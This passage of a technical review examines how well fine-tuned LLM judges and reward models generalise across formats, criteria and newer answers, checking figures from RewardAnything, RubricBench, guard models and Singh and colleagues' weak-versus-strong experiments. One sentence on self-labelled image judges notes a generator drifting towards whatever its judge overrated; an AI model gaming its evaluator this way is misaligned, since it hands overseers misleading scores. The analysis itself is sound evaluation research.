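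Merging did worse than joint training here, the reverse of the Prometheus 2 result. Zangooei and colleagues explain this by how sharply each training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. For a single weight, let $a$ be the best value for single answers and $b$ the best value for pairs, and let $h_a$ and $h_b$ measure how sharply the two losses curve. If a share $w$ of the training examples are single answers, joint training leads to roughly

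$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w h_a a + (1-w) h_b b}{w h_a + (1-w) h_b}.$$

When the pairwise data hardly constrain a weight, $h_b$ is close to zero and the weight stays near $a$. Merging instead moves every weight, including these, the same fraction of the way towards $b$. Pairs whose responses differ only in whether they meet the criterion should constrain the weights relevant to that criterion and hardly constrain those for style or length.

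This explains why joint training could win on their data, but their account of why it lost in Prometheus 2 is less convincing. They say Prometheus 2's two training sets were collected separately, but Kim and colleagues made the pairs from the same questions and answers as the single-answer set. Other differences might explain the loss. In Prometheus 2, the paired answers could differ in many respects at once, and one judge had to learn 1,000 criteria and work in both formats.

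Researchers can also train a single-answer judge from pairwise labels. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with RL. The judge scores two answers from 0 to 10 in separate prompts and gets a reward if the better answer has the higher score. Because it never sees the answers together, their order can't affect the scores. The labels still don't define what a score of 7 should mean.

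More pairwise training doesn't always improve scoring. *Pair2Score* (2026) trained essay graders first on pairs and then on absolute scores. A single pass over the pairs improved scoring more reliably than longer training, and how well a model ranked pairs did not by itself predict whether its scoring would improve.

### Other scales and longer lists

A format can also change in smaller ways, for example from a five-point to a ten-point scale. Even prompted judges are sensitive to such changes. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing the scale's range, switching between whole numbers and continuous scores, or adding negative numbers moved about one text in five to a different category. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between judges and humans, averaged over six benchmarks, was highest on a 0-to-5 scale and lowest on a 0-to-10 scale.

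A fine-tuned judge that did worse on a ten-point scale would therefore count as narrow only if its performance dropped more than its base model's. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. It varies the width, end points and offset of the scale for seventeen prompted judges while keeping the answers and criteria fixed. Running the same variations on a fine-tuned judge and its base would show how far training had tied the judge to one scale. Renaming the verdicts, say from "A" and "B" to "first" and "second", would be an even smaller change, and a judge that could not handle it would have learned little more than which token to output.

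Users can sometimes avoid an unfamiliar format by converting the task to one the judge was trained on. They can rank five answers with a pairwise judge by running all ten comparisons and counting the wins. They can also compare two answers with a judge trained on single answers by scoring each separately, as Huang and colleagues did with Prometheus. These conversions require extra runs or produce ties, and pairwise comparisons cannot establish whether the best of the five answers is good enough to pass.

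## Does the verdict change when the criterion changes?

The most direct way to test whether a judge ignores the criterion it is given is to change the criterion in its prompt and keep the answers the same. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, but most of their adapted prompts asked for a quality that any good answer would have. Since then, researchers have trained judges on many criteria at once, tested them on criteria absent from training, and reversed criteria.

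### A judge trained on 150 principles

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 short criteria, which they call principles, about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. For example, one favours plain language without jargon, and another an encouraging tone. They used 150 to train a judge called RewardAnything and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

RewardAnything receives a principle, a question and a list of answers. It writes its reasoning, scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Yu and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B with RL on about 4,000 lists. Most of the reward depended on how well the scores and ranking matched the labels, and it fell more when the model swapped two answers of very different quality than when it swapped two similar ones.

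In one RewardAnything example, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the scoring principle requires gentle teasing. The model gave a serious refusal with legal alternatives a score of 1 because it had no humour, and gave a refusal that joked about an "Earn It Heist" a 4. Both refusals would probably have done well under an ordinary safety criterion.

The table shows how often each judge put two answers in the right order on RABench, where guessing would give 50%.

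| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything, reasoning turned off at test time | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| Trained by SFT instead of RL | 62.3 |

Judge training raised an 8B model's accuracy on new principles by more than ten points, almost matching GPT-4.1. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuned judges are inherently task-specific classifiers.

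SFT on the same varied data, however, left the judge nine points worse than the untrained model, so varying the criterion did not prevent the drop. Yu and colleagues suggest that SFT leads a judge to memorise its training data. Another possible reason is that the SFT judge stopped reasoning before its verdict, since its training examples contained scores and rankings but apparently no written reasoning. RewardAnything also lost eight points when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

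RewardAnything's gain over the base model is probably smaller than it looks. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If $A$ is the accuracy and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = 2A - 1.$$

For seven of the nine judges Yu and colleagues tested, the reported $\tau$ is within 0.03 of the value implied by accuracy. The exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's accuracy implies a $\tau$ of 0.43, but the reported value is 0.53. Most likely, these two models sometimes failed to produce a usable ranking, and the failures counted against their accuracy but not their $\tau$. If so, Qwen3-8B ordered about 76.5% of pairs correctly when it gave a ranking, and about half of RewardAnything's lead came from producing usable output. Yu and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, the same limit used in RewardAnything's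 training.

### How new were the held-out principles?

The 50 test principles were absent from training, but they came from the same hand-written pool and fell under the same five headings. A test principle about illustrative examples could easily have closely resembled one of the 150 used in training. Yu and colleagues do not report checking for such overlap, so the result shows only that RewardAnything can apply new principles of the kinds it was trained on.

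Four large models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) scored and ranked the test answers separately, and an algorithm looked for the longest ordering that at least three of them supported. The same four models labelled the training data, so a judge could do well partly by learning how they interpret principles. Three of the four were also among the judges tested on RABench.

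Two people checked each ranking in the test set, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time. This check is useful, but accepting a finished ranking of eight or nine answers is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

A bigger problem is that a judge can do fairly well on RABench without knowing the principle. For each principle and question, ten models of very different ability tried to follow the principle. The stronger models probably succeeded more often, so a judge could get many pairs right by picking the answer that seemed better in general. It could also guess the principle from the answers, for example if most of them tease the user and a few don't. The version of RewardAnything that never saw a principle scored 67.4%, and FsfairX, a reward model not trained to follow principles, scored 71.4%.

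RABench also never tests the same answers under two different principles. Yu and colleagues did that in a smaller experiment, using questions for which the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the right one. RewardAnything picked the right answer 82.5% of the time when the principle was to focus only on correctness, and notably less often when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight.

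Yu and colleagues also found that asking for "accurate and detailed" answers could give worse results than only saying that good responses are preferred. They think the judge became less accurate because the goals were listed without being ranked. But on these questions, asking for detail favours the wrong answer, so a judge that followed the criterion should have done worse. This seems to be evidence that RewardAnything uses its criterion.

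### Benchmarks that barely need the criterion

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled answer pairs. In each pair, one answer satisfies a principle and the other does not, and three annotators agreed on both judgments. The seven principles include clarity, accuracy, relevance and avoiding repetition.

They also trained a 70B judge to say whether an answer satisfies a principle, using 33,000 examples with 1,414 distinct principles drawn from human feedback. The judge's score for an answer $a$ to question $q$ under principle $c$ is

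$$r(q,a,c) = \log p(\text{Yes} \mid q,a,c) - \log p(\text{No} \mid q,a,c).$$

This judge was right on 91.6% of PrincipleBench. A reward model trained on the same questions and answers, but with no principle in its input, was right on 89.5%, a difference of only about ten pairs. All seven principles describe qualities that improve an answer under almost any standard, so a judge can do very well without seeing the principle.

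The table compares four tests of judges that are supposed to follow a criterion. Guessing would score 50% on each. The first and last rows show Pitis and colleagues' results for Prometheus-2 with and without the criterion in its prompt. The middle rows compare separately trained judges.

| Test | Without the criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 |
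| RABench | 67.4 | 81.9 |
| Pairs with two opposing criteria | 50 | 80 |

RewardAnything scored 73.5% on PrincipleBench, well below the reward model that was never given a principle. The comparison was uneven, so the gap doesn't show that RewardAnything works only on principles written by its own developers. RewardAnything was given both answers together and had to be right in both orders, so guessing would have scored 25%. The reward model scored each answer separately. On another benchmark, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, so its sensitivity to order probably explains part of the gap.

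There is better evidence that the 70B judge uses its principle. Wang and colleagues ran it on JudgeBench, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. It scored 76.3% with a principle chosen to suit each category of question, and 70.9% with the same principle, accuracy of information, for every question. The judge and the answers were the same in both runs, so changing the principle must have changed some verdicts.

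*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for a judge to succeed by rating general quality. All the answers to a given instruction came from one model, and annotators removed pairs that differed too much in style or writing quality. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more.

Dedicated reward models and judges did badly on this test. The best reached a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.133, compared with 0.513 for a prompted Gemini 3 Flash, and Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. But many prompted models also did badly. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.048, and LMUnit, a judge built on it, scored 0.081. Training did not make LMUnit a general evaluator, but there is no sign that it made the model narrower.

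The dedicated judges also had to work out the constraints from the instruction. In a second version of the test, Wen and colleagues gave general models a checklist of the constraints, and Qwen-2.5-72B's $\tau$ rose to 0.181. The dedicated judges did not receive the checklist, so their low scores don't show how well they would have followed an explicit criterion.

### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criterion and kept the answers fixed. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no judge training, to judge whether an answer to a health question met one criterion. They took 1,000 conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and used a third, Mistral-7B, to write a reversed version of each criterion.

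| Verdicts under the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In nearly all the cases where the verdict stayed the same, the judge marked the answer as meeting neither criterion. The judge may have ignored the change, but the verdict could also be right. For example, if the original criterion is "states the correct starting dose" and the reversed one is "states a wrong starting dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both, so the verdict should not change. If the reversed criterion were instead "does not state the correct starting dose", every answer would meet exactly one of the two.

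Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the criteria's meaning was reversed, but they don't report how many were strict opposites. The flip shares would count strongly against the judges if all of the reversed criteria were strict opposites, but if many were not, a good judge might also have scored well below 100%.

In a companion experiment, the judge was weak even with ordinary criteria. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and another meant to violate it, and the judge assessed each separately. In 493 such pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time, and it gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it was right on about 60% of answers. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with that accuracy would get both verdicts right in 36% of pairs and both wrong in 16%, which is close to the observed results.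 Some of the errors may be Mistral's, since it may not always have written the answer it was asked for.

A judge whose verdicts were close to random should have changed about half of them when the criteria were reversed, so weakness of this kind doesn't explain why so few changed. Either the judge also leaned heavily towards "not met" on the real answers, or many of the reversed criteria were not strict opposites. Random variation doesn't explain the result either, because Bagaria and colleagues sampled the verdicts at a fairly high temperature, which makes outputs more variable and should have produced more changes.

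Whatever the causes, a judge can have a very low flip share without any judge training. A similarly low share for a fine-tuned judge would be evidence against fine-tuning only if the judge's base model changed its verdicts more often on the same test.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether one could predict the judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. They trained PubMedBERT, a small encoder for medical text, on about 43,000 criteria from the same health benchmark, with only the criterion as input and the judge's verdicts as labels.

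Plain accuracy is misleading here because one verdict was much more common than the other. For Gemma's answers, the encoder was right 82.6% of the time, but always giving the more common verdict would have been right about 89%of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases, so always giving the same verdict scores 50%. The encoder's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers.

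Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion alone, because some criteria are much harder to meet than others. Most answers to a health question probably suggest seeing a doctor, and far fewer give the correct dose of a second-line drug. The association might therefore reflect differences in difficulty rather than verdicts reached before reading the answer. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is why they ran the reversal experiments.

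A useful control would be to train the same encoder on human verdicts about the same answers. If it predicted those just as well, its success with the judge's verdicts would be better evidence about the criteria than about the judge.

### Larger prompted judges do use a rubric

Stronger prompted judges respond much more to a change in criterion. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a checklist to serve as the rubric for each question, without seeing the answers. The table shows the accuracy of four prompted judges with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the experts' rubric.

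| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose by 46 points with the experts' rubric, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed. The judges gained much less when they checked answers against their own rubrics, so the improvement came from the content of the experts' rubric, not from having a list to check. The judges can use the right criteria when given them, but they struggle to work them out themselves.

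Even with a good rubric, the judges sometimes identified that an answer failed a criterion and then disregarded the failure. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge wrote that the second answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues found several errors of this kind. Such judges interpret the criterion correctly but give it too little weight, so they are not criterion-blind in the usual sense.

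Prompted judges can also rely on the convention that higher scores are better. In the scale-reversal study described earlier, Kim and colleagues tested seven prompted judges on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations, making 1 the best score instead of 5 or 10 reduced agreement by at least two points more than running the same prompt twice did. Larger models were not reliably less affected. Qwen3.5-122B was affected more than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks.

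### Specialised judges with custom criteria

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five specialised models on criteria supplied in the prompt. One was Prometheus 2, which is meant to accept custom criteria. The other four were safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. The tasks included spotting harmful advice, personal information and text that could damage a brand's reputation.

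On average, all five did worse than Qwen2.5-7B with a simple prompt. ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. Llama Guard 3 partly applied the new criteria but had trouble with brand damage, which is far from the safety categories it was trained on. Granite 3 Guardian, the best of the five, beat Qwen2.5-7B in four of six categories. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that fine-tuning makes a judge less flexible.

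That is a reasonable description of the safety classifiers, which their developers designed for fixed categories. The result for Prometheus 2 is harder to interpret. The model had to give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score from 1 to 5, often without the reference answer it normally gets, so the format changed along with the criterion. Biskupski and Kleber mention both as likely reasons for its poor results.

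The baseline was also unusually strong for its size. Biskupski and Kleber had already tested a range of general models, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only one with 8B parameters or fewer that met their accuracy threshold. Mistral-7B, the base model for the 7B version of Prometheus 2, did not meet it. Prometheus 2 may have done worse than Qwen2.5-7B simply because it started from a weaker model. The test set was also small, with 534 items and one annotator.

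### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Newer safety classifiers are designed to accept a new criterion each time they run. *RePolicy* (2026) separates guard models with predefined categories, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, from those that take a policy or criterion from the user, such as DynaGuard and later versions of Granite Guardian.

A bank and a medical chatbot need different rules, and a company may change its rules faster than it can retrain a model. To handle this, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained guard models to detect violations of policies written by the user. They report that these models detect traditional kinds of harmful content better than guards with fixed categories and are competitive with frontier reasoning models on free-form policies.

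OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the same approach. The developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses the 20B version as a baseline.

With a long policy, the guard also has to find the relevant rule before it can apply it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) has the model search a tree of policies to select one, then judge the agent's action by that policy. The model selected the right policy in 93.1% of cases and reached 93.7% accuracy on safety verdicts. Users can edit the tree, but if the model selects the wrong policy, even a perfect classifier will apply the wrong criterion.

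In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on 10,939 examples, including policy counterfactuals, where a change to the policy can change the right verdict on the same behaviour by an AI agent. For example, sending a customer's address to a courier might be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. A guard that ignores the policy cannot get both cases right, so training on them pushes the guard to use the policy in a way that training with a constant criterion would not.

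Their 4B guard was right on 89.3% of their own test set but only 71.8% of DynaBench, the benchmark that Hoover and colleagues built. The 17.5-point drop could mean that the guard is partly specialised to the kinds of policy it trained on, or just that DynaBench is harder. Overall accuracy can't separate these explanations. A more direct measure would be how often a guard correctly judges the same behaviour under both of two opposing policies, compared with its base model.

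## Does a judge hold up on new questions and on answers from newer models?

A judge whose format and criterion never change still meets new material, because users ask new questions and developers release new models. Singh and colleagues treat these as two separate changes. They describe the input of a pairwise judge as a draw from

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R},$$

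where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions and $\mathcal{R}$ the distribution of answers. (The product is shorthand, since an answer depends on its question.) An experiment can then change one distribution and leave the other alone.

Earlier work on reward models had also separated new questions from new answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models when the prompts, the responses or both differed from the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In a second test, they kept the questions and had Llama-3-8B write new answers. Singh and colleagues applied this separation to judges that write out their reasoning, and asked what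 happens as the models being judged improve.

### Weak and strong answers

Singh and colleagues used two sets of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four "weak" models answered correctly 17% to 26% of the time, and five "strong" models did so 42% to 50% of the time.

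The strong models are meant to represent newer ones, but they are only slightly newer than the weak models. Singh and colleagues give release dates of June to October 2024 for the weak models and September 2024 to March 2025 for the strong ones. The experiment therefore mainly tests how judges handle better answers, and all nine models are old by now.

Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the style of the better model. The weak and strong sets cover the same questions. GPT-4o was the teacher model.

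The researchers trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with three recipes: SFT, DPO, and both losses added together. For each combination, they trained one judge on weak answers and another on strong answers, using 70,000 mathematics pairs for each judge. No judge trained on answers written by its own base model.

### The measures

Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the consistent accuracy, on answers of type $e$, of a judge trained on answers of type $t$. Three of the measures compare such scores on questions absent from training:

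$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{BackCompatibility} = \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weak answers grades strong answers instead of weak ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on strong answers by replacing that judge with one trained on strong answers. BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy on weak answers after the same replacement.

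The fourth measure keeps the type of answer fixed and compares new questions with questions from the training set, using freshly sampled answers for both:

$$\text{QuestionGen}_t = \text{Acc}_{t,\,\text{unseen}}(J_t) - \text{Acc}_{t,\,\text{seen}}(J_t).$$

When Ministral-8B was trained with both losses, the version trained on weak answers scored 56.72% on weak answers and 53.26% on strong ones, so FutureProof is 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46. The version trained on strong answers scored 60.86% on strong answers, so RefreshAdvantage is 60.86 − 53.26 = 7.60. It scored 58.82% on weak answers, so BackCompatibility is 58.82 − 56.72 = 2.10. It scored 67.30% on strong answers to questions it had seen in training, so QuestionGen is 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44.

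The table gives the scores for mathematics questions absent from training. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | Training | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | SFT + DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
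| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | SFT + DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | SFT + DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong answers instead raised accuracy on strong answers for all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (In the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain is for Mistral-24B with DPO, but in its table of scores that judge gained 4.4.) Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but the direction was the same for all nine judges in both comparisons.

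The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the paper reports scores only for the two Mistral models. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, and training on strong answers raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

### Are the judges narrow, or are the answers harder?

Singh and colleagues conclude from the negative FutureProof values that judges do not generalise reliably to stronger models. But strong models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot.

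There is good evidence that errors by stronger models are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 general models, none trained as judges, check one another's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same difficulty among frontier models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

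The same-base control can be applied here too, because the paper's raw scores include the untrained models.

| Base model, no judge training | Weak answers | Strong answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | −3.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | −2.7 |

The untrained models lost an average of 3.5 points of accuracy going from weak answers to strong ones, and the nine judges trained on weak answers lost 3.6. Training on weak answers raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones, so almost all of that gain carried over. Some of it may come from giving a usable verdict or from being less sensitive to the order of the answers. Even so, these judges seem able to handle answers from stronger models. On MMLU-Pro, too, the untrained models lost about as much as the trained ones.

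### Why RefreshAdvantage is cleaner

FutureProof compares one judge's performance on two sets of answers, so the result reflects both the judge's limitations and any difference in how hard the answers are to judge. RefreshAdvantage avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same answers.

A simple model shows what remains. Suppose that

$$\text{Acc}_e(J_t) = s_t + d_e + m\,[t = e],$$

where $s_t$ is the general skill a judge gets from training on answers of type $t$, $d_e$ is how easy answers of type $e$ are to judge, and $m$ is a bonus when the training and test answers are of the same type. Then

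$$\text{FutureProof} = d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}} - m,$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}} + m,$$

$$\text{BackCompatibility} = s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}} - m.$$

RefreshAdvantage is therefore a less confounded measure of $m$ than FutureProof, but some confounding remains. It would be positive even if $m$ were zero, as long as training on strong answers made a judge better at judging answers of every kind. Half the difference between RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility isolates $m$.

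On the mathematics data, RefreshAdvantage averaged 4.1 points and BackCompatibility averaged −1.1, which gives a matching bonus of about 2.6 points. The bonus was positive for all nine combinations. The judges had specialised, since each kind of training helped most with its own kind of answer. On MMLU-Pro the bonus was only about one point.

This estimate conflicts somewhat with the same-base control. If mismatch with the training data explains 2.6 of the 3.6 points lost on strong answers, difficulty explains only about one point, yet the untrained models lost 3.5. The additive model may be too simple. It assumes that, apart from the bonus, judge training helps equally with both kinds of answer, but the gain over the untrained models, averaged over the two kinds of training, was 21.3 points on strong answers and 18.8 on weak ones. The untrained models also scored close to the guessing rate,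 where a change in difficulty is hard to measure. Mismatch could plausibly account for anywhere from almost none of the drop to most of it. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the 19 points that training added.

A judge that sees a reference answer may have less trouble with this, since it doesn't have to find the flaw in a long argument. That might be why the small encoder built by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues lost so little accuracy on model families left out of its training.

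### Updating an old judge

Judges trained on strong answers did almost as well on old answers as the judges they replaced. On mathematics, the change in performance (BackCompatibility) ranged from −3.3 to 2.1 points. Mistral-24B trained with DPO lost 2.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes DPO-trained judges as consistently improving here. On MMLU-Pro, the judges trained on strong answers did about as well as the old judges on weak answers, or slightly better. A lab with the resources to retrain from scratch therefore has little reason to keep the old judge.

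An option that takes less compute is continual training, where the old judge trains a little longer on the new answers. Singh and colleagues trained the three DPO judges that had learned from weak mathematics answers for one more pass, this time over strong answers.

| Base model | Tested on | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | New judge, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong answers | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
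| | Weak answers | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong answers | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| | Weak answers | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong answers | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| | Weak answers | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

The paper describes further training as a success, reporting that it consistently improved future-proofing and that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappeared for the two Mistral models. The scores do not support the second claim, since the judges trained from scratch were still ahead by 4.3 and 3.7 points on strong answers. Only the Llama judge achieved a large part of the available gain, a little under half.

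FutureProof moved closer to zero for all three judges, but for the two Mistral models this was mostly because accuracy on weak answers fell. A judge can improve its FutureProof score by getting worse on weak answers, which is another reason to prefer RefreshAdvantage. With a looser DPO setting that let the judges move further from their starting point, both Mistral judges were worse on strong answers than before the extra training.

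Retraining also depends on where the new labels come from. Singh and colleagues had known answers to label the new pairs, but for open-ended tasks one option is to let the judge label its own new training data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tried this with a judge of generated images. As the image generator trained, the frozen judge agreed less and less with an outside panel. Updating the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and over five rounds the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19. This setting is harsher than a new model release because the generator learned from the judge's scores and could drift towards whatever the judge overrated.

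### New questions

Almost every judge did worse on questions absent from its training, as shown by negative QuestionGen values. On mathematics, 17 of 18 values were negative, and the average drop was 4.9 points. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with both loss functions. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 reported values were negative, between −1.1 and −4.5.

These drops came from training, not from harder items. On the same mathematics questions, the untrained models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on average between the two sets.

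Training can improve a judge's performance on new questions and still leave this gap. Mistral-24B, the worst case above, started at about 38% on both sets of questions. Training raised it by 43.6 points to 81.3% on seen questions, and by 33.1 points to 71.1% on new ones.

The extra ten points probably come from the judge remembering the questions. During training, it saw several pairs of answers to each problem, along with GPT-4o's explanation of which was better. If it remembers that the answer to a problem is 42, it can easily judge a new solution. Larger models tend to memorise more, and Mistral-24B usually had the largest gap within a recipe. On average, about 3.4 points of the 4.9-point advantage on seen questions remained when the test answers came from the other group of models. The advantage should have vanished if the judges had instead memorised the style of particular answers.

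Singh and colleagues suggest that exposing judges to the questions they will evaluate could improve them considerably. That could be useful to someone who runs the same benchmark for years. It also means that a test set that reuses training questions will overstate a judge's accuracy on new questions, even if every answer is new.

### Distribution shift or a task-specific classifier?

These results mostly look like ordinary distribution shift. Nearly any trained model loses accuracy when test data differ from its training data, and Lin and colleagues found such losses in reward models built from three base models.

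These results are also not evidence for or against the main part of the classifier claim, because the tests all used the same criterion and format. A judge that ignored both could still have scored perfectly on every test.

The drops could reflect reliance on a shortcut. Weak models' wrong answers often contain surface errors, so a judge trained on them might learn to look for contradictions and fail to check arguments that are internally consistent. That would produce a matching bonus like the one in the mathematics data. One test would be to insert contradictions into strong models' wrong answers and see whether the judge trained on weak answers catches up with the one trained on strong answers. Even if it did, relying on contradictions would be a less serious fault than relying on length, because a contradiction is a legitimate reason to distrust a solution.

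### Judges across domains

Results are more mixed when the material changes more widely. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared general models with eight specialised judges on four benchmarks. Among these, JudgeBench has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content, and PPE contains multilingual preference pairs. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models they compared and of their own judge, also called JudgePanel.

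| Model | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, general | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| Think-J-32B, specialised | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 40.2 |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B, specialised | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, specialised | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |
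| JudgePanel, adapted to each benchmark | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 |

The specialised judges did not consistently beat the general models. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model without judge training, beat all eight specialised judges on every benchmark except RewardBench. Among the smaller judges, CompassJudger2-7B beat the general Qwen2.5-7B on all four benchmarks, but JudgeLRM-7B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on three.

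Qian and colleagues attribute this to training on narrow data and cite Skywork-Critic-70B, which did well on RewardBench and poorly on JudgeBench. The example is weaker than it looks, because the drop is mostly due to JudgeBench being harder. Skywork-Critic scored 25 points lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 21 points lower. Skywork-Critic also had the best JudgeBench score of the eight specialised judges.

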